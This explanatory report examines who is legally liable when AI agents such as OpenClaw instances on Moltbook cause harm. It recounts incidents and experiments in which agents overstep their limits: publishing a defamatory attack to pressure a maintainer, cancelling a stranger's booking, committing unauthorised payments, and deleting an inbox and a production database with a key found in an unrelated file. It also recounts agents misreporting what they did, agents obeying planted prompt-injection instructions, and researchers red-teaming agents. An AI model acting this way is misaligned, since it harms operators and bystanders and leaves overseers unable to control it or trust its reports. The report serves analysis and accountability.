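# Who is liable when an AI agent on a third-party platform causes harm

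## The four parties behind an agent that acts in public

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and act without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers its user, an agent with a mailbox, a payment card and a few website logins can send emails, place orders and publish posts. Since early 2026, many private individuals have run such agents on websites they don't own. Sometimes an agent's actions harm someone who has no connection with it, and that person will want to know whom to sue.

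Four parties could be liable for harm an agent causes. The model provider is the company that trains the language model and offers it, usually through a paid interface and sometimes as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The harness developer makes the harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools, a schedule and access to accounts. The operator, or owner, is the person or firm that starts the agent, instructs it and gives it access. The platform host runs the service on which the agent posts, trades or meets other agents.

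*Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) describes an agent that sends away $500 of cryptocurrency because a stranger planted an instruction where the agent would read it, a trick known as prompt injection. MacCleery, a policy advocate, considers whether the platform, the developer, the marketplace that distributed an add-on, or the human who gave the agent its access would be liable for the loss. MacCleery's answer for the United States is "probably no one". The article argues for new rules and cites no court decision on the point, so this answer is an untested hypothesis.

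### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Researchers have closely studied the harness OpenClaw and the platform Moltbook. Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw in Austria in late 2025 as a weekend project. It had already had two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, when the programmer Willison (2026) described it in January 2026 in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It is open source under the MIT licence, so anyone may copy, change and run it for free. An operator installs it on a computer, links it to a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and connects it to a model of their choice. *Agents Unleashed*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as defaults, with models from Google and OpenAI among the alternatives.

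Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said that OpenClaw challenges the idea that one provider must tightly control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. Dividing that control among several providers also creates more possible defendants. A victim at least knows which company to contact first when one firm sells the whole package.

Control of OpenClaw has since passed from Steinberger to a foundation, though he keeps much of it. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenAI hired him in February 2026 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the program would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit with paid staff. According to OpenClaw's own announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while leading a team at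 OpenAI, which is also a major donor. In late November 2026, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) still listed Vincent Koc as the foundation's chief architect. The harness developer is therefore now a non-profit whose leading technical decision-maker works for a model provider, and thousands of outside contributors have written parts of the code.

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote while people may only watch. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched it in late January 2026. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), he said that his own OpenClaw agent had built the entire site without human-written code. The paper also describes Moltbook and OpenClaw as technically independent, though many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw.

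Meta said on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta's AI research unit, and the parties disclosed no price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. Meta soon published terms that make users "solely responsible" for their agents, as Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* reported. Meta apparently still owned Moltbook in October 2026, judging by a rival's launch notice in ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), which names Meta beside Moltbook.

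Meta also has a personal agent, Muse. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up between early September and late October 2026, and that Mark Zuckerberg wants to connect billions of these agents in one network. If Meta builds that network on its own models, it will be model provider, harness developer and platform host at once.

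### One comment, from instruction to injury

Getting an agent onto Moltbook takes little effort. The operator sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill, which consists of text files with instructions. A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent a new ability. The agent registers with a single request to Moltbook's server, without logging in first, and sends the operator a claim link. The operator then verifies the agent by email and with a post on X, according to *Form Without Function*, a University of Passau study (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). These steps tie the agent to an email address and an X account, which may not carry the operator's real name.

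Suppose the agent posts a comment on Moltbook at three in the morning. Much earlier, the operator filled in a few text files: one with the agent's personality and rules, one with facts about the operator, and one with recurring tasks. OpenClaw's scheduler, the heartbeat, starts a session every 30 minutes by default. In each session, the harness gathers the relevant files, saved memories and new forum posts, and sends them as text to the model provider's server. The model returns more text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as publishing a comment or running a command. The harness carries out the request with the owner credentials, meaning the passwords, access keys, card details or login sessions that let an agent act as its operator. The platform accepts the key and displays the comment. If the comment is about someone, they are the third person, and they may first learn that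 the agent exists by reading it.

Buying goods or deleting files follows the same route with a different tool and password. Agents use this route often. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an experiment with OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, the researchers scheduled a session every 20 minutes and obtained about 400 sessions per agent in a week, all run from one shared checklist.

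### What each party controls and can see

The operator makes the most choices, picking the harness, model, accounts and forum, and deciding when to switch the agent off. *When Agents Talk*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), calls the result "delegated agency" because the operator's files set what the agent talks about and how. But the study also describes outcomes that no single human directly controls once agents respond to each other's posts. The agent can also edit its own files, as *Agents Unleashed* notes, so the rules in force at the time of an accident may not be the ones the operator wrote.

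What the operator sees depends largely on settings that few people open. OpenClaw runs a scheduled check called a heartbeat. An older version of its documentation gives "none" as the default destination for heartbeat messages, while in a newer version OpenClaw sends the results to the owner as a direct message. The operator can read the logs afterwards, but Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026), a law firm's note for company lawyers, warns that logs and agent memories may be incomplete or hard to audit.

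The harness developer controls the defaults. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent can run any command on the computer, read and write files, and message anyone on the channels it has. In the standard set-up for a single operator, commands run without approval prompts, which the document describes as intentional. It advises operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage in advance. The project closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits the harm a program can do). *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, brought stronger sandboxing, approval controls and auditing. The developer ordinarily doesn't see what a particular agent does, because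 the program runs on the operator's machine.

The model provider decides through training how the model responds to suspicious instructions, and it can close a customer's account. It receives the text of every call, which may include passages from the operator's mailbox. But it doesn't see the context, and from the text alone it may be hard to tell a real accusation from a draft of a novel, or an owner's photo folder from a friend's. A provider that released its weights for download receives no calls from agents that run on other people's computers, and has no account to close.

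A platform host normally controls who may join, what appears and what comes down. Moltbook's host has also supplied part of the agents' instructions. The site's skill has each agent set up a recurring task to fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. Willison immediately worried that the site's owner could turn malicious or that an intruder could take over the site.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the everyday use of this power by recovering 41 archived snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files and comparing agents' behaviour before and after six changes. When the host capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their first-day activity fell by 88%. When it rewrote the checklist around 1 March and added a line against posting merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Encouraging agents to upvote good posts had little effect until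 the host made it an explicit step. One change went wrong, with the share of posts flagged as spam rising by 87% after the host added puzzles for agents to solve and relaxed the rules on following. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing fast anyway. Even so, the host directed its agents more closely than a newspaper directs the contributors to its letters page, giving them something close to a new to-do list every half-hour.

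The host cannot see the operator's half of the instructions. The files are stored on private machines, and Moltbook has no access to them, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). The host also cannot be certain that an agent wrote a given post, since people can publish through agent accounts, as 10a Labs points out.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, see the same pattern across AI supply chains in general. Their Microsoft-funded paper, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observes that developers know their models' weaknesses and users know what the models are eventually used for, but no party knows both. It concludes that putting the whole burden on any one party would make that party answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The paper is about regulation, and its point applies only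 partly to compensation, because the law sometimes makes a party pay for harm it could neither know about nor prevent.

### Ways of being liable

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. The outcome depends largely on what the defendant could have foreseen. A developer's written warning about manipulation can therefore help its defense by alerting the operator, but the warning is also evidence that the developer saw the danger.

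Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The familiar example is a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them, even without fault of one's own. For example, an employer is liable for harm caused by an employee's careless driving on a delivery round, even if the employer chose and trained the driver carefully. The related law of agency covers a person (the agent) who acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. An "agent" in computing is a program, and calling it an agent does not make it one in the legal sense.

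These rules determine whether a given party is liable to the victim, but not how several liable parties divide the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court sets a loss at $10,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the operator and 40% to the platform host, but the operator is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to find to pay. Under joint and several liability, the host pays $10,000 and has a worthless $6,000 claim against the operator. If each party owes only its own share, the host pays $4,000 and the victim bears the other $6,000. A contract between the operator and the host can shift the loss between them, but it does not ordinarily take away the rights of a victim who never signed it.

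### The running example

An invented case brings all the parties together. A private person, the operator, installs an open-source harness on a home computer and pays a commercial model provider for the use of its model. The operator gives the agent a mailbox and a payment card, asks it to handle errands and keep up with an agent forum, and registers it there. The mailbox login also opens the online storage where a friend has shared a photo folder. One night the agent reads a post in which somebody has planted instructions. By morning it has done four things, none of which the operator asked for or approved:

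1. It has published on the forum a false accusation against a named person.
2. It has bought $3,000 of goods with the card, through the operator's customer account, from a shop that bars agents.
3. It has posted on the forum a stranger's private data, which it found in the mailbox.
4. It has deleted the friend's shared photo folder.

The author of the planted post used a throwaway account, and nobody can find them.

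The elements of this scenario are realistic. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts from the site's first weeks as explicitly malicious, including attempts to harvest passwords and to make agents run commands. It also found harmful posts within ordinary discussions about trading and tools. These figures don't show how many agents acted on the malicious posts. Shops also turn agents away. Amazon blocked Muse from buying on its site over concerns about how Muse handled customers' credentials and account data, Yildirim reported.

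The accusation and the private data appear on the forum, where the host can take them down. The purchase and the deletion happen on other companies' systems, and the forum's only role in them was carrying the planted post.

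## What incident reports show about who bore the loss

In 2026 several agents did things much like those in the running example. One published an attack on a named person, another promised money that its operator didn't have, and others deleted data. In each case the operator had given the agent an ordinary job, and no published account gives prompt injection as the cause. Unlike the running example, these cases have no missing wrongdoer. The loss must stay with the victim or fall on one of the four parties or the company whose system the agent misused.

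### Strangers

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement through its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to its own blog, where it had accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

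In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his own blog, Shambaugh (2026) calls the agent's 1,100-word text defamatory and describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The damage is hard to quantify. About a quarter of the comments that he saw across the internet took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply, which he thinks has worked for now. But he considers himself an unusually well-prepared target, because he had recognised the author as an agent before the attack appeared and had already removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports.

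Ars Technica soon admitted its error, and the reporter apologised. Nobody could demand the same of the agent's operator, because nobody knew who it was. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously.

According to that anonymous account, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the agent was a social experiment. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog often about the work. When it reported that somebody had commented, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says the only guidance afterwards was a message telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

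The agent acted through its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. This set-up is close to the worst case for a victim, because Shambaugh did not know whom to name in a claim and would have had to find out whose model wrote the post before blaming a model provider.

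It is also unclear how much the operator knew. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The timing supports the first explanation. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Its long posts also followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and typed them. But the operator could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and the activity record covers only what the agent did on GitHub.

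Even the most likely version of events doesn't clear the operator of blame. The agent's personality file included instructions not to stand down and to push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. If the operator wrote those lines, Shambaugh regards the attack as a predictable result of negligence or apathy. If the agent added them itself, which OpenClaw allows, the operator wasn't checking. But the file also included instructions, in coarser words, to behave decently and not to leak private matters.

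Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped. He had found some clues to the operator's location but didn't share them because he didn't want a witch hunt. His posts don't mention a payment or a lawsuit, so he appears to have borne the loss.

In an Australian case, the person who lost a place on a gym waiting list may not know that an agent was involved. The broadcaster ABC reported in August 2026 that a man it called Andrew had used an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes. According to The Next Web's retelling, *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's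 place, as a test, and that Andrew was now third.

Andrew told the agent to reverse this, but it couldn't. The booking software checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding someone to a waiting list, but not before cancelling. The stranger would have to rejoin the waiting list at the back. Andrew then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw. The company told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and nobody appears to have contacted the stranger.

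The accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked for anything, which could matter in court. The Next Web interprets ABC's report to mean that the cancellation came first. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, implies the same order as Axios but relies on the ABC report. If Andrew asked first, he was seeking something that no legitimate feature offered, as the security researcher Florian Roth argued. If the cancellation came first, the stranger lost the place when Andrew wanted only a gym booking. Some online commentators doubt the whole story, partly because the original blog post about it looked machine-written and has since gone offline.

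Few people would sue over a place in a gym class, but the case adds a possible defendant. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the firm Thomsons, told ABC that the candidates include the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. The operator is outside the four parties because it neither built the agent nor invited it to use the booking system, but its software let one customer cancel another's place.

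### Operators and the people around them

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. *AI agents* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes how the agent texted people connected with the event and, after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access but not to commit him to a large payment. Yao (2026) uses this distinction in *Acting with AI* to analyse the case in law.

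Heyneman could not pay for the sponsorship that the agent had promised, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The Star presents this as the cost of entry, not as compensation, so the organisers apparently never received the sponsorship. This is the only payment in any of these cases.

The agent ran on Tasklet, a commercial product from the startup Shortwave, so Heyneman at least knew which company had made it. Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, advised users to let an agent draft any number of emails but to check each one before the agent sends it. Such a check would probably have prevented the promise if it had also covered text messages. Lee's advice leaves it to the user to require that check. The report doesn't mention any contribution from Shortwave toward the loss.

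Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to organise her mailbox, and it started deleting messages by the thousands, according to The Star. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by Li, a consulting actuary, reports that the agent, OpenClaw, irreversibly deleted her inbox. Both accounts are second-hand, and they leave the extent of the loss unclear. In both, the agent used Yue's own access to her mailbox and deleted messages that belonged to her.

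In a smaller case from the same winter, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had an OpenClaw agent that sent him a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other people in his contacts. The harm was mostly annoyance, but the messages came from Boyd's account, and his contacts would naturally have blamed him.

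PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, suffered the largest business loss among these cases. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane, the founder, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. As Botcrawl retells it, the agent searched files unrelated to the task, found an access key for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and used it to delete the wrong storage volume, which also held the backups. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deletions, without requiring confirmation.

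Crane attributes the loss to "systemic failures" at two heavily marketed vendors. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more weight on the decision by PocketOS, the customer, to use the agent with production-level access instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. These views are compatible. Nobody told the agent to use the key, but the key was in a file the agent could read, and Railway had given the key far more access than its purpose required.

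The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Botcrawl reports that the newest usable backup was three months old, so records had to be rebuilt by hand, and that Railway later recovered the data. Some of the loss therefore fell on the rental firms, which had not chosen the agent or its settings. They needed the missing records to rent out cars and take them back. Unlike Shambaugh, they had a contract with an identifiable company.

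### The cases side by side

| Case | Task the operator gave | What the agent did | Credentials | Who bore the loss | Reported payment or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2026 | Arrange a speech or meetings | Agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 francs | Not reported | Heyneman, the operator; the organisers missed out on the sponsorship | Heyneman paid nearly €4,000 to attend |
| Boyd, early 2026 | Send a daily news digest | Sent over 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed contacts | Boyd's iMessage access | Boyd, his wife and his contacts | None |
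| Shambaugh, February 2026 | Fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it | Published an attack on a maintainer | The agent's own accounts | Shambaugh, a stranger | None |
| Yue, February 2026 | Organise a mailbox | Deleted messages by the thousands | Yue's mailbox access | Yue, the operator | None |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test environment | Deleted the live database and backups | A Railway key from an unrelated file | PocketOS, the operator, and its customers | Railway recovered the data |
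| Gym, reported August 2026 | Book classes, then move up a waiting list | Cancelled another person's place | Probably Andrew's gym account | A stranger | None |

Operators bore at least part of the loss in four of the six cases. In the other two, Shambaugh's and the gym's, a stranger to the operator bore all of it, and neither stranger is known to have received any compensation. PocketOS's customers and Boyd's contacts were also outsiders, but they had some connection with the operator.

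None of the accounts describes a payment by a model provider, a harness developer or a platform host. Railway, the service on which the agent acted, came closest by recovering PocketOS's data, which Railway's own design had made easier to delete. None of the accounts mentions a lawsuit.

Who bears the loss may depend on which credentials the agent had (see the credentials column). An agent with its owner's logins can easily damage the owner's property, as Yue's did. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had only its own accounts, which protected its operator but no one else. Security advice to isolate an agent from personal data is sound, but it mainly protects the person who follows it. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern, and the gym case doesn't fit it well, since that agent probably used its owner's account and still harmed a stranger.

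The table lists no harm that happened on an agent forum, although MJ Rathbun's operator said that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Agent platforms have also had security failures, which affected many more people than any case in the table. Li recounts that within days of Moltbook's launch, the security firm Wiz found an exposed database key. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, and could rewrite the posts that agents were reading. Moltbook briefly went offline to fix the problem. On ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, reviewers had found 341 malicious exploits by February 2026, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. Operators were the likely victims in both episodes, and Li mentions no compensation for them.

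Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, also lists no suit over the conduct of a private operator's agent. It lists a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged part in deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, as well as suits by patients against health insurers that used AI to deny care, and it discusses the gym case as an open question about liability. The article is a news overview, not a search of court records, and claims may have been filed since. Authorities reacted faster when the operator was a large AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

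### Why the count may mislead

Six cases can't show how often agents cause harm or how often victims get their money back. People told these stories because they were striking, and the tellers are an unusual group. Yue works at an AI laboratory, Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Heyneman and Crane founded technology companies. Shambaugh could recognise an agent and had a blog on which to answer it. A stranger without that knowledge, such as the person on the gym's waiting list, may never learn that an agent caused the harm. That person's loss is on record only because Andrew talked to a journalist. The table therefore probably understates how often losses fall on strangers.

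Overreach that helps the operator is also less likely to become public, because the operator has little reason to complain. Andrew, for example, moved up a place to a stranger's disadvantage, and Li mentions an OpenClaw agent that escalated a dispute with an insurer, which then reopened an investigation. Payments could also be missing from the reports because a shop that refunds an unwanted order, or a software company that quietly credits a customer's account, has no need to announce it.

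Most of the accounts also come from one side. The operator in the Shambaugh case is anonymous and had a motive to play down any involvement. Crane was a customer in dispute with his suppliers. The agent's "confession" is text it produced when Crane asked it to explain itself, listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it matches what caused the deletion, so Railway's records of which key sent which command would be better evidence. Li similarly notes that the audit trail is thin for Yue's inbox and the insurance dispute, and that working out what the agent did and why was not straightforward.

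The sample is also narrow. Four of the six agents ran on the self-installed OpenClaw, and all six incidents happened before Muse became widely used in the autumn of 2026. Claims could become more common once many users can seek compensation from a single wealthy company, unless its terms make users bear the loss.

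## What experiments and measurements show about tracing agents and preventing harm

To win damages, a victim usually has to name a defendant and show that the defendant's conduct caused the loss. Shambaugh could not have named the operator while the operator was anonymous. In a negligence claim, the victim must also identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Researchers have gathered evidence on all three points, much of it from Moltbook, where the posts are public, and OpenClaw, where the code is public.

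### Finding the person behind an agent

Moltbook's registration figures are a poor measure of how many people use it. At the end of January 2026 the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its exposed database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so one person with a short program could create as many agents as they liked.

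By 9 February the site had 2.45 million registered agents, according to *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), but few of them wrote anything. That study collected 68,228 posts, discarded the 58% that were automated spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and found that 4,217 agents had written the rest. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, counted 181,585 agents that posted or commented between 27 January and 15 June.

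A person with 88 agents is still one defendant, so the ratio of agents to owners matters less to a victim than the information Moltbook has about that person. The owner records that Wiz saw contained an email address, an X handle and an X display name.

Lai and colleagues tried to interview the owners of some Moltbook agents. They identified the owners through the X accounts linked to the agents' profiles, then wrote to them on X or through public contact details, such as an email address or a personal website. They drew up two recruitment groups of 50 agents each and offered $30 for an interview, and 11 owners completed one. The others may have declined, so the number doesn't show how many were out of reach, but owners who can be reached could also ignore a victim's complaint.

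After Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site in an internal message as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. An outsider can trace an agent only to an X account and any contact details the owner has made public. A victim who wants the owner's legal name and address may still need help from Moltbook, X or an email provider.

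### Telling agents from people

A victim may also need to know whether an agent wrote the harmful post, because an operator whose agent wrote a false accusation can at least argue that the software acted alone. A person who typed the accusation and published it through an agent's account is its author and cannot make that argument.

Wiz found that Moltbook could not distinguish humans from agents, because anyone could publish as an "agent" with a simple request to the server. Posters had to solve a puzzle, but *When Agents Talk* reports that both humans and language models could get past it. The paper also found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Some famous agent posts never existed. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* mentions a fake in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details.

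In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, tried to separate agents from people by the timing of their posts. Li reasoned that an agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they like. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with very erratic timing scores above 1.

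Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the study treats the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were unclear. The study also traced six widely shared themes, such as agents founding a religion, and none started with a clearly autonomous account.

A 44-hour outage provided a check on this method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and every owner then had to log their agents in again. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with people operating those accounts, but timing can also be irregular because an owner switches their computer off at night. The study also found no link between an account's timing and either the content of its posts or the characteristics of its owner's X account.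 The method can give a rough estimate for the whole site, but it can't establish who wrote a particular post.

The breach made it harder to tie a post to the account's owner. Anyone with a leaked access key could post as the agent it belonged to, and Wiz edited an existing post without logging in. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. A post from before that night is therefore weak evidence against the account's owner unless other records support it.

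Some of the 4,060 private conversations in the database also contained access keys for OpenAI's models. A stranger could have used such a key to run an agent at the key owner's expense, and the model provider's billing records would then have identified the owner instead of the stranger.

### Showing what caused the harm

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the running example, described in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 (a model with downloadable weights) and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent used email and the chat service Discord, and could run any command on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

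Three of the four acts in the running example have a counterpart in the results:

- **False accusation.** A researcher posed as the owner and told an agent about a made-up emergency involving a named man. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. It failed to post it on Moltbook only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.
- **Private data.** An agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the email itself, the agent sent it, complete with that number and a bank account number. Another agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine.
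- **Deletion.** A stranger asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own mail set-up, and the owner had to reinstall it. On another occasion the same agent deleted its memory and instruction files for someone who had merely copied the owner's display name.

In another case, an agent followed a rules document that an outsider could edit at any time. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server, and shared the document with a second agent without being asked. The attacker could then have harmed the second agent's owner without ever contacting that agent.

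The study doesn't show how often these failures happen, because the testers were looking for them and needed only one example of each, and the agents had wider permissions than a careful owner would grant. The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator commands, and another refused to change a bank account number in stored emails, although it was technically able to.

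Causation is hard to prove even with full information. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same model and had the same owner, but when the same researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. A victim who argues that a better-trained model would have prevented the harm has to explain why the same model can refuse in one agent and comply in another.

An agent's own report is also poor evidence. The agent that wiped its email setup reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

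Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the lost mail set-up. They list as candidates the stranger who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set access controls, the harness developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the model provider whose training left the agent open to pressure. They don't choose among them and conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

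That conclusion mixes the problem of tracing what happened with the problem of dividing the blame. The researchers could reconstruct almost exactly who had said what to which agent, because they had the chat records, controlled the machines and knew the attackers. But they had no rule for deciding how much blame each party should bear. A victim outside the laboratory would usually lack the records as well.

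### How often agents meet planted instructions

On Moltbook, agents regularly come across text meant to direct their actions. Estimates of how much vary because the researchers counted different things. MacCleery mentions about 500 posts with planted instructions, and Ning Li cites the Simula Research Laboratory's figure of 2.6% of content. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classified 12.8% of 370,737 posts as adversarial. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained wording that could lead another agent to act, which can include harmless advice on installing a tool.

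These counts of posts don't show that any agent obeyed. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured obedience in the laboratory, using attacks that an automated system developed. On average, planted text succeeded in more than 60% of the tests on OpenClaw and more than 20% of those on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In older tests of agents that use tools, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 1% of the time.

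The gap between the old and new results suggests that a model's score in one setting is weak evidence of its safety inside a harness with memory files and skills. The attacks also differed, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the harness. A purpose-built attack probably works more often than a typical post on Moltbook. Still, anyone who connects an agent to such a forum in late 2026 would struggle to argue that manipulation was unforeseeable.

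### What developers disclose about their precautions

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 widely used agents had published by 31 December 2025. The agents include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's browser Comet, as well as products for businesses. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent. They found all eight only for Claude Code, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries overall.

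| Precaution or disclosure | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions for the user | 10 |
| No documented practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |

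Approval steps depend on the type of product. Three command-line agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands. Four browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments. Users cannot easily step in once Comet or Browser Use has started.

The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations, but they didn't test the agents. An empty entry means they found no public information, so the developer may have a safeguard it hasn't described. They invited every company to correct its entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The figures are nearly a year old, and OpenClaw and Muse became popular after the cut-off.

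The Index can still help a victim by showing what precautions other developers take. If nine competitors run their agents in a sandbox, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to use one.

### Whether the precautions work

There is much less evidence on how far a given precaution reduces harm. A file of written rules takes the least effort, and the operators of MJ Rathbun and of PocketOS's coding agent both relied on one in part. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) set out to test whether such a file restrains four coding agents at four boundaries, following a preregistered plan. An error in the experiment spoiled the main comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the file changes what an agent does at a boundary.

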